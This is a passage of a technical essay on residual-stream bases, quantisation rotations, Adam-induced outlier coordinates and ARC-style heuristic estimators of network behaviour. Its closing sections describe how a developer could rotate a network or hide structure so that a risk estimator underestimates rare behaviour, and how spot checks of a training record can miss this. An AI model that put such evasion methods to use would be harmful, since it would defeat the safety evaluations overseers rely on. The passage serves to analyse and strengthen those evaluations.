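Karasan's invariant alternatives gave the same scores in every basis and separated texts with and without the evidence about as well as the shuffling method did. In this case invariance made the decisions reproducible but not noticeably more accurate. Unlike an estimate of an average output, his count of directions also has no true value to compare it with.

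### Rotating a model before rounding it

Quantisation stores a network's weights, and often its activations, with only a few bits per number. The rounding step usually depends on the largest entry. With 4 bits, for example, the vector (7, 0.4) gets a step of 1 and becomes (7, 0), an error of 0.4. If we first rotate the original vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (4.67, 5.23). The step is then 0.75, the first entry rounds to 4.48, and the error is 0.18. Rotation often helps in language models because a few of their coordinates are far larger than the rest.

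In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of the language model LLaMA-2 7B before rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits. The rotated models computed the same function before rounding, but afterwards their average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by up to 13 percentage points. When the rotations were random Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size, the difference was up to 6 points.

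More recent studies confirm that rotation matters, but most don't measure this spread. *SQuAT* (2026) trained a smaller LLaMA model further with the rounding in place, and leaving out the rotations still lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. In *ApexQuant* (2026), Hadamard and fully random rotations led to almost the same rounding error, 0.3419 and 0.3424. *Any Orthogonal Transform Will Do* (2026) reports that random rotations and a cosine transform changed the distribution of values in an image-upscaling model about as much as the Hadamard transform did. *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?* (2026) found a standard deviation of at most 0.03 bits between random seeds on artificial data of width 256. None of these results contradicts the 13-point spread, because none of the studies measured how a whole language model's accuracy varies between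 random rotations.

*Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) gives one possible reason why the choice of rotation matters. Part of its bound on the rounding error grows with the square of the number of persistently large channels if the Hadamard rotation is fixed, but only linearly if the rotation's signs are random. The paper therefore suggests sampling several sets of signs and using calibration data to choose among them.

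Quantisation is weak evidence that a heuristic estimator should depend on the basis. Rounding changes the function differently in each basis, so the 13 points are a real difference in behaviour, and an estimator that predicts the rounded models should give them different estimates. The full-precision models behave the same in every basis, so an estimator has no such difference to predict for them.

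A basis that is good for rounding can be bad for variance-only propagation. The stream described earlier has one coordinate with standard deviation 100 and 511 with standard deviation 1. When the large coordinate is near 100, 4-bit rounding sets almost all the others to zero, which gives each an error of about 1. A random rotation reduces the typical error to about 0.6. But for a neuron that reads an ordinary coordinate, the same rotation raises the estimated variance from 1 to about 20. A developer who rotates a model to store it in less memory could make variance-only estimates much worse without meaning to.

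*SpinQuant* also shows how easy it is to search through an orbit. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find a rotation with a low loss after rounding. The search took 100 steps and about 25 minutes for the 7B model, and the rotation it found beat the best of the 100 random ones. The lower loss was a real improvement, but a developer could search for a misleadingly low risk estimate in the same way.

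## Do trained networks have a privileged basis?

Rotating a language model before rounding it helps because a few coordinates of its residual stream are far larger than the others. The stream can be rotated without changing the function the model computes, so the function cannot explain why large values line up with single coordinates rather than random directions. The architecture favours single coordinates for the hidden units inside a layer, but in the residual stream the cause has to lie mostly in training.

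### The neuron basis

A ReLU layer privileges the basis of its hidden units even when its weights are random, because it cuts off negative values separately for each unit. We can measure the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails. (The excess kurtosis used earlier is this number minus 3.)

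Suppose the inputs to the units of a wide ReLU layer are independent standard normals. About half of the outputs are then zero and the rest are positive, and the kurtosis across the units is about 5.4. If we rotate the output vector at random, each new coordinate mixes many units, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. This difference exists before any training, so no choice of optimiser can prevent it. It makes the units' directions special, but it doesn't show that each unit has its own meaning.

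The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so if the normalisation also has no separate gain for each coordinate, the architecture treats all directions in the stream alike.

### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Trained transformers don't fit this picture. Tim Dettmers found that certain stream coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause. They used a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280, and called a value an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. On a batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with outliers.

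To avoid an arbitrary threshold, they also computed the kurtosis across the coordinates of the stream at each token and averaged it over many tokens. If the model's features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation. A kurtosis of 3 in the original basis would not have ruled out a privileged basis, since Gaussian features would give that value in any basis.

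Kurtosis is very sensitive to a single large coordinate. If one of 512 coordinates is 100 and the others are around 1, the kurtosis is about 460, and making the large coordinate larger can't raise it above about 510. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2025) shows that when one coordinate dominates a vector like this, the kurtosis grows in proportion to the vector's width. A wider model can therefore have a higher kurtosis even if its basis is no more privileged.

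Elhage and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the heavy tails. The first was LayerNorm, which depends on the coordinates. When they replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, the tails became, if anything, heavier. The second was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the trained model at random, its loss changed much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

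They also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when writing to the stream and undid it when reading. In exact arithmetic, this is the ordinary model with its stream written in other coordinates, so only rounding could make it behave differently. It trained as well as the original, and its stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the vectors had heavy tails again once a layer had undone the rotation. In the second model, every read and write had its own rotation. This model trained equally well but had only small tails, so the outliers seem to depend on many layers working in the same coordinates.

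This left Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, as the strongest operation known to depend on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively identified it as the cause, because they had reached it by elimination and could not rule out another mechanism.

### Why Adam depends on coordinates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data and η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

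−η m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by about η.

Adam's steps depend on the coordinates we use for the weights. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Leaving out the factor −η, Adam's first step is (1, 1). If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's step is still (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. SGD's steps do not depend on the coordinates in this way. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that if we rotate the weights and the loss together, every later SGD step rotates with them.

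This proof implies that SGD makes no coordinate of the residual stream special, except by chance, if the initial weights are independent normal numbers with the same variance throughout each matrix and the normalisation has a single gain. Under these conditions, rotating the stream turns one possible starting point into another that is equally likely, and SGD turns the two into trained models that differ by the same rotation. All rotated versions of a trained model are therefore equally probable, so SGD should give a kurtosis of about 3.

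For Adam, the argument works only for reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, which preserve its step. Training can therefore favour the coordinate axes as a group, although the random starting point determines which axes become outliers. The argument doesn't explain why a few axes become such large outliers.

### Changing the optimiser

Kaul and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without its dependence on the coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, runs Adam on the result and rotates the step back. The models in the table had a single normalisation gain and a modified attention formula, explained below. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

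| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, like Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. The two optimisers that do this in the model's own coordinates produced strong outliers, while the other three produced few or none. The SGD runs were eight times longer than the rest, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. Momentum doesn't break SGD's symmetry, so the argument above doesn't explain the value of 5.0.

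Raising ε also weakens Adam's normalisation, because when ε is much larger than √v, Adam's step is roughly proportional to m, as in SGD. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ slowed the growth of kurtosis in a model with 130 million parameters. Lowering the learning rate also slowed it, as did replacing Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that normalises in rotated coordinates.

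The attention formula also mattered. In ordinary attention, the softmax function gives each head positive weights that add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something. It usually attends to the first token, where the outliers are largest. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of softmax, so all the weights can be close to zero. They tried each change alone and both together, in longer training runs. The table gives the kurtosis for models with 130 million parameters.

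| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

With the modified softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam removes 96 to 99 per cent of the kurtosis above 3. With ordinary softmax, the same switch removes 88 per cent for later tokens and 13 per cent for the first token in GPT-2, and none in the Llama 2 model. OrthoAdam had no effect in the Llama 2 model until Kaul and colleagues changed the softmax too, although they regard the outliers and the attention to the first token as unrelated.

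This is hard to explain, because softmax acts inside the attention heads and never on the stream's coordinates. If OrthoAdam drew its random matrices uniformly from all rotations of the weights, the argument for SGD would apply to OrthoAdam too, and the kurtosis should be about 3 with either softmax. Some step of the actual training must still favour the coordinates, possibly the random matrices themselves. For a weight matrix with a million entries, a random matrix that rotated all of them together would have 10¹² entries. OrthoAdam added less than 1 GB of memory to the training of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, so the matrices it used must have been far more restricted.

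Normalisation gains are another source of outliers. When Kaul and colleagues used OrthoAdam and the modified softmax but gave RMSNorm a separate gain for each coordinate, as Llama models do, the kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 380.9. With LayerNorm it was 188.4. With Adam instead of OrthoAdam, it was 230.4 for RMSNorm and 244.7 for LayerNorm. Separate gains break the rotational symmetry during training, even though one can fold them into the weights afterwards. Elhage and colleagues' model had outliers without such gains, so Adam and the gains each seem to be enough to cause them.

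So the optimiser explains nearly all of the effect in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that have a single gain and the modified softmax. In these models, the two changes together lowered the kurtosis for later tokens from 351.9 to 3.0. Most language models in use have ordinary softmax or separate gains. In such models, much of the effect can remain when the optimiser changes, and its cause is only partly known. *S2D* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with SGD, and concludes that the size of the outliers is a preventable artefact of AdamW, a variant of Adam. The outliers do seem preventable, but Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that changing the optimiser may not be enough.

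### Does training need these coordinates?

The usual coordinates might also help Adam train faster. Maes and colleagues tested this by computing the gradient as usual, rotating it, applying Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotating the resulting step back. When they rotated all the weights of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 together, training took 16 per cent longer. A small vision transformer took 96 per cent longer, while ResNet-50, an older kind of image classifier, was barely affected.

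The slowdown depended on which weights the rotation mixed. Rotating each layer separately slowed training less than rotating all the weights together, and mixing only the weights that lead into the same unit didn't slow it at all. Some rotations helped. GPT-2 trained faster than in its usual coordinates when Adam ran along the singular vectors of each layer's gradient matrix, recomputed every 200 steps.

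These results don't show that the coordinates of the residual stream are useful, because rotating all the weights also mixes layers and hidden units, and the hidden units already have a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues' independent rotations changed only the stream's side of each matrix, and the loss was the same within noise. OrthoAdam mixed more of the weights and still reached almost the same perplexity as Adam, although a 16 per cent slowdown might be hard to see in the final perplexity.

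Several newer optimisers choose their own coordinates. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write them in a common form. If G is the gradient of a weight matrix, R a rotation and f a rule that depends on the coordinates, such as Adam's, the update is proportional to

−R f(RᵀG).

SOAP and Muon, another recent optimiser, both take the eigenvectors of GGᵀ as the columns of R. If we rotate the stream on the output side of the matrix by Q, then G becomes QG and the eigenvectors become QR. The input to the rule f is still (QR)ᵀQG = RᵀG, so the update becomes Q times the old one. For this matrix, then, the optimiser no longer depends on the stream's coordinates.

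ARO chooses R partly according to f. In Gong and colleagues' tests on models that use up to 8 billion parameters per token, ARO trained them 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as Muon. Efficient training evidently doesn't require normalising each weight in its original coordinates.

According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), every publicly disclosed optimiser among 28 top-scoring language models is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Evidence from models trained with Adam may not carry over to Muon models. But developers who use Muon usually still train the token embeddings with an Adam-style rule, and these embeddings are added directly to the residual stream. Muon models could therefore still have outlier coordinates, particularly if they also have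 separate gains.

### Can we read meaning from single coordinates?

An outlier coordinate can be large without representing anything. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla makes the much stronger claim that the usual coordinates already work as a basis of readable features. He uses only the sign of each coordinate. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or numbers, he takes 50 example tokens and finds the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. A new token then scores one point for each of these coordinates whose sign matches the category's.

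He measures the separation by AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random other token, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5. Across four language models, the best single coordinate averaged 0.77 to 0.84, and the combined score reached 0.98 to 0.99. In models with random weights, the best single coordinate reached only 0.60 to 0.68.

The comparison with random weights shows that training created the information, but not that the information lies along the coordinate axes, because a random basis could give similar numbers. Suppose a category differs from the rest of the vocabulary by about half a standard deviation in a typical coordinate of a randomly rotated stream of width 2,560. The differences across coordinates are then approximately normal with standard deviation 0.5, and the largest is about 1.8. If that coordinate is positive for half of the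 other tokens, it is positive for about 97 per cent of the category, which gives an AUC of 0.73. If the coordinates were independent, a vote over all 2,560 would identify the category almost perfectly. The half standard deviation is an assumption, so this calculation doesn't refute the claim, but it shows why the experiment needs a rotated copy of the same model as a control.

Nalagatla's other evidence has the same gap. In a trained linear classifier, 99.9 per cent of the weights had the signs his method predicts. We would expect this in any basis whose coordinates are nearly uncorrelated, because the best weights then have the same signs as the differences between the category and the other tokens. He also flipped the signs of a category's coordinates while the model was running. The category's tokens became much less likely, but only when he flipped about 200 to 500 coordinates; flipping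 one did nothing. This suggests that the model uses directions spread over many coordinates. He claims only that the usual basis is good enough for reading features, not that it is unique or optimal.

### Do separately trained models share a basis?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. McCann compared nine Pythia language models trained from different random seeds, each with 70 million parameters and a stream of width 512. For pairs of models, he ran the same text through both and found the orthogonal matrix R that best maps one model's stream vectors to the other's. He concludes that R is indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation.

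Part of his evidence doesn't distinguish a rotation from a mere reordering of the coordinates. He measures the distance between R and the identity matrix I by the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For an orthogonal matrix this equals

√(2d − 2 tr R),

where tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of a random rotation is close to 0, so the distance should be about √1024 = 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99. However, a random reordering leaves one coordinate in place on average, which gives 31.97. He also found that the eigenvalues of R are spread evenly around the unit circle, but those of a large random reordering are spread almost evenly too.

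The distance from R to the closest reordering is more informative. It would be 0 if the models differed only in the order of their coordinates, and about 22.6 if they also differed by random sign flips. McCann measured 29.6, which he says a random rotation would give. So most directions in one model's stream don't correspond to any single coordinate in another's.

The rotation also doesn't make the models identical. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. Without R, its reconstructions in most layers were worse than always guessing the average vector. With R, they recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance, but the strengths of individual features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between models. In much smaller models that he trained himself, the weights also remained clearly different after he searched over reorderings, rescalings and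 rotations, so separately trained models differ by more than these symmetries.

R can look random even when the models have outlier coordinates. Suppose six outlier coordinates in one model correspond exactly to six in another, and the other 506 directions are randomly rotated. The distance to the closest reordering would fall by less than 0.2, so this match could easily go undetected. Adam may align a few strong directions with the axes and leave the rest in a basis that depends on the random seed.

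It is also compatible with Nalagatla's measurements. He reads the signs within one model, using examples from that model, and does not assume that coordinate 47 means the same thing in another model. The two claims would conflict only if training gave every coordinate a distinct meaning and used the same set of meanings in every run, because R would then be close to a reordering of the coordinates with sign flips.

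Each work has a single author, and neither settles how strongly training favours the axes. McCann's models are thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, while Nalagatla studied models with up to 32 billion parameters but without the rotated control. A better test would apply both methods to the same models and repeat the sign test after a random rotation. The models would be trained from several seeds with each of two optimisers, Adam and a rotation-equivariant one.

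A privileged direction need not be a coordinate. In a 2026 post, Guda organises the stream around the direction that the final matrix assigns to the token the model predicts. This direction rotates with the stream, so it has the same relation to the activations in every basis. It lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the activations vary most, which Guda finds striking. In a stream of width 4,096, a random direction is typically within about 1 degree of perpendicular to any given direction, so the predicted token's direction is somewhat closer to the main directions of variation than chance would suggest.

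## Should an estimator use the privileged basis?

Adam and separate normalisation gains for each coordinate tend to line up the largest activations in a residual stream with its coordinate axes. The axes in a model's file are therefore evidence of how training shaped the model, and rotating the stream hides this evidence without changing the function. A practical estimator has to leave out most of the statistics, and how much accuracy it loses by doing so depends on the basis. With unlimited computing power the basis wouldn't matter, since the weights determine the exact average output in any basis.

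Suppose the 512 coordinates of a stream are independent but not Gaussian. Every fourth-order cumulant that involves two different coordinates is then zero, so 512 numbers describe the full table of fourth-order cumulants. After a random rotation, nearly all of the table's 69 billion entries are nonzero, and an estimator that keeps only one per coordinate misses almost all of the fourth-order structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why this could matter for trained networks: particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important during training, so an estimator would probably need extra information about which of them to track. A good basis provides such information with little computation.

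### When averaging over the orbit reduces the error

We can compare using the delivered basis with averaging over all bases by their squared errors. The algebra is standard, but its application to heuristic estimators does not come from a paper. Let T be the true value, which is the same on the whole orbit. Write φ for the estimate from one copy of the network and ψ for the average of φ over all copies. The error of one copy is

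φ − T = (ψ − T) + (φ − ψ).

If we square this and average over the orbit, the cross term disappears, because ψ − T is the same for every copy and φ − ψ averages to zero. This leaves

average of (φ − T)² = (ψ − T)² + average of (φ − ψ)².

In the two-coordinate example, the true variance is 4 and the estimates are 3 + cos 4θ, which average to 3. The first term is (4 − 3)² = 1, and the second is the average of cos² 4θ, which is 0.5. The estimate for a randomly rotated copy therefore has an average squared error of 1.5, and averaging the estimates over rotations reduces it to 1.

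*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) describes the same split for predictors in general, and notes that averaging a predictor over the group never raises its test error if the target is invariant. Averaging over a random subset of the group can give most of the benefit. *Data Augmentation* (2026) shows that this divides the second term by the size of the subset, so ten random rotations would give 1 + 0.5/10 = 1.05.

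All of this assumes that every copy in the orbit is equally likely. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) likewise assumes in its proof that the group preserves the measure that defines the average. It also covers targets that lack the symmetry, for which averaging adds a fixed error. A network's average output always has the symmetry, so this added error is zero here. But training may produce some copies more often than others. If it always leaves the two-coordinate stream unrotated, averaging raises the squared error of the basis-dependent estimate from 0 to 1.

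Now suppose a case between these extremes, where training leaves the stream unrotated with probability p and otherwise puts it in a uniformly random basis. The basis-dependent estimate then has an average squared error of 1.5(1 − p), which is less than 1 if p is above 1/3. At p = 1/3 both estimates have an error of 1, but averaging the two estimates reduces the error to 0.83.

In wide streams, a much smaller p is enough to justify using the delivered basis. Take the earlier stream of width 512, in which one coordinate has standard deviation 100 and the others 1, and a neuron that reads one of the ordinary coordinates. The neuron's true variance is 1, but over random rotations the variance-only estimates have a mean of 20.45 and a standard deviation of only about 1.7. Their average squared error is about 381, of which about 378 comes from the error in the mean and about 3 from the spread around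 it. Averaging over rotations removes only the second part, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. In the original basis the error is zero, so using the delivered basis is better once p exceeds about 0.8 per cent.

For this to work, training only has to align the one large direction with an axis. The 511 ordinary coordinates have equal variances, so rotating them among themselves doesn't change any estimate. This fits the evidence from trained models, in which outliers follow the axes but most other directions seem to depend on the random seed. If the ordinary directions had unequal variances, however, the estimate could be wrong even in the delivered basis.

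One could test this directly by running variance-only propagation on a trained transformer and on many rotated copies of it, then comparing all the estimates with sampling results. If the estimates for the original were no more accurate than those for a typical rotated copy, the original's basis would not help this estimator.

### Applying the test to each symmetry

Reordering the hidden units meets the condition for averaging almost exactly. With the independent normal weights that Wu and colleagues use, every order of the units is equally likely at the start. SGD and Adam apply the same rule to every weight, so swapping two units before training swaps them in the trained network and has no other systematic effect. All n! orders therefore remain equally likely after training. Even an estimator with little computing power can't benefit from the order in which it receives the units, because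 it could shuffle them itself and do just as well. The exception is when a developer sorts the units after training, for example to delete the least important ones, but anyone can repeat the sorting on a shuffled copy.

Rescaling is different because there is no uniform distribution over scales, so initialisation has to favour some of them. With a variance of 2/n in every layer of width n, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights both start with a squared length of about 2. Gradient descent with small steps then preserves the difference between the two squared lengths. To see why, multiply the incoming weights w_in by c and divide the outgoing weights w_out by c. The loss doesn't change, so its derivative at c = 1 is zero, which gives

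w_in · G_in = w_out · G_out,

where G_in and G_out are the gradients for the two sets of weights. A small step of size η changes the squared lengths by −2η times the left side and −2η times the right side, so both change equally.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, also shrinks this difference. At 0.01 per cent per step, the difference falls to 14 per cent of its initial size after 10,000 steps. Adam divides each gradient by a different number, so it doesn't preserve the difference and can leave units less balanced.

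Making the two lengths equal approximately recovers, from any rescaled copy, the scale that gradient descent tends to produce. But that scale may not be the best one for estimation. In the earlier example with outgoing weights of 1 and 3, balancing the lengths made the K = 1 rule return 8 instead of the correct 10. So an estimator that is sensitive to scale should normalise the units in whichever way suits its approximations, and it loses little by ignoring the scale in the file.

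Whether an estimator should use the given basis of the residual stream depends on how the network was trained. If the initial weights have no preferred directions, the normalisation has a single gain and the optimiser is SGD, every rotation is equally likely. The given basis is then no better than a random one, just as the given order of the units is no better than a random order. If the optimiser is Adam, or if each coordinate had its own gain during training, the basis carries information that averaging over rotations would discard. An estimator that receives only the weights has no record of how the network was trained, although the kurtosis test described earlier can sometimes reveal a privileged basis.

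### The training trajectory as an input

ARC proposes to give the estimator much more than a basis. Wu and colleagues repeat a 2025 conjecture that analyzing the weights can match any other method, including sampling, if the estimator also receives the training trajectory or whatever process selected the weights. They reason that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. If the conjecture is true, we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

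ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, which existing methods can handle if it is wide enough. The inductive step would be a rule that updates the estimator's advice after every gradient step. The advice might be a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. For a stream with one outlier, this distribution could give a larger variance to the weights that write to the outlier's coordinate. Describing this takes the coordinate's position and one variance in the delivered basis, but in a rotated copy the position becomes a direction, which takes 511 numbers at width 512.

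The plan may not work. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But the plan also requires that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which the director considers less than 50% likely.

The question of invariance still applies to a trajectory, because its weights are also written in some basis. Suppose we rotate the stream by the same matrix Q in every snapshot of a training run. For SGD, Maes and colleagues' proof implies that the rotated snapshots are exactly what training would have produced from the rotated starting point. The trajectory therefore contains no preferred axes beyond those that the gradients define, and these rotate too.

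The rotated snapshots of an Adam run are generally not an Adam trajectory. Adam's step doesn't rotate with the gradient, as in the earlier example with two weights.

To rotate an Adam trajectory consistently, we must also rotate the optimiser. The rotated optimiser turns each gradient back to the original coordinates, applies Adam there, and then rotates the step, so Adam's running averages for each weight stay tied to the original axes. An estimator that receives both the snapshots and this rotated update rule can be invariant and still use those axes. It is an example of the earlier estimator G(θ, B), with the optimiser providing the separate input B, the basis.

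Gradients also carry information about the original coordinates. At the end of a GPT-2 training run, Maes and colleagues recorded the largest gradient entry over 1,000 batches. It was 0.883 in the usual coordinates and 0.015 after a random rotation of all the weights. For a second model, trained with Adam in rotated coordinates, the values were 0.220 and 0.009. The second model's gradients were also concentrated in the usual coordinates, so the architecture must contribute to the concentration. These rotations mix hidden units as well as stream coordinates, so we can't tell from these values how much of the effect comes from the stream.

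### Finding the basis again

We can often find the useful directions again in a rotated copy. For the stream with one large coordinate, we only need to run the network on 100 random inputs, record the activations and take the direction in which they vary most. By a standard approximation, this direction is about 1.3 degrees from the correct one, whatever the rotation. If we use it as the first axis and choose the others arbitrarily, variance-only propagation gives the ordinary neuron a variance of about 1.02 instead of 20. In this case, having the original basis only saves us 100 runs and a short calculation.

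*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher speaking only for himself, allows an estimator to use randomness to decide which parts of a system to analyse closely, but not to assume that the parts it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. By this standard, an estimator may still sample activations to determine the axis, provided that it then computes the variance along that axis from the weights.

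More generally, if an estimator does better in the delivered basis than in rotated ones, the activations or the weights must be specially related to that basis. A rotation moves the activations, the weights and the directions of that basis together, so the relation still exists in the rotated copy, and a long enough search could find it. The delivered basis is thus a hint that saves search, but that search can take a great deal of computation.

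For example, suppose one coordinate of the stream takes the following values, and all the others are independent standard normals:

| Value | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4536 |
| 1.33 or −1.33 | 0.2727 each |
| 6 or −6 | 0.0005 each |

This variable is symmetric about 0, with variance 1 and fourth moment 3, so its moments and cumulants match those of a standard normal variable up to the fifth order. A neuron that takes this coordinate as input exceeds 5 on about one in 2,000 inputs, while the Gaussian estimate is one in 3.5 million.

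In the original basis, a few dozen samples of each coordinate are enough to show that one coordinate is almost always 0 or ±1.33. An estimator given a rotated copy can't detect that special direction from cumulants up to the fifth order, and the table of sixth-order cumulants has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ entries.

An estimator can sometimes use a shortcut to find the special direction, because the network has to use that direction. If a neuron depends only on the special coordinate, its weight vector points exactly in the special direction in every rotated copy. The estimator could therefore test every neuron's weight vector as a candidate axis. This might not work if every neuron depends on a mixture of several such directions.

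### When the maker chooses the basis

A developer who wants a low risk estimate might deliver the two-coordinate network rotated by 45 degrees, so that variance-only propagation gives 2 instead of 4. We can guard against this by treating the delivered basis as one of several candidates and scoring each one by the sum of the squared covariances between different coordinates. The delivered basis scores 2² + 2² = 8, and the basis of eigenvectors of the covariance matrix scores 0. An estimator that uses the basis with the lowest score returns 4, so a misleading basis does no harm as long as the search finds a better one.

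This protection fails if the maker hides something that the search can't find. In a rotated copy of the stream with the five-valued coordinate, the delivered basis scores 0 because all the covariances between different coordinates are zero. Nothing then triggers a further search, and the estimator underestimates the rare event by a factor of more than 1,000. Invariance doesn't help either, because covariance propagation gives the same estimate of once in 3.5 million in every basis. So unusual structure in a delivered basis can be a useful hint, but its absence is not evidence that the network is safe.

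A network's maker can also do much more than rotate the stream. In the same post, ARC notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it appears. It argues that an estimator could probably extract facts from the training process that it could not feasibly get from the finished model.

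This works best for a developer who observes its own training run and worries about what gradient descent has produced. An outside evaluator who doesn't trust the developer also has to check the record. The evaluator could start from a recorded snapshot, run the optimiser for one step on the recorded data and compare the result with the next snapshot. This check would detect a rotation of a whole Adam trajectory but not of a whole SGD trajectory, though the axes of an SGD run carry no information anyway.

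Checking a few steps is not enough, though. If the developer rotates the stream once in a run of a million steps and otherwise trains normally, a check of 100 random steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the rotation. Comparing all neighbouring snapshots would reveal it, because the weights jump while the loss stays the same. Neither check would detect structure that the developer hid in the initial weights, since every later step could be genuine.
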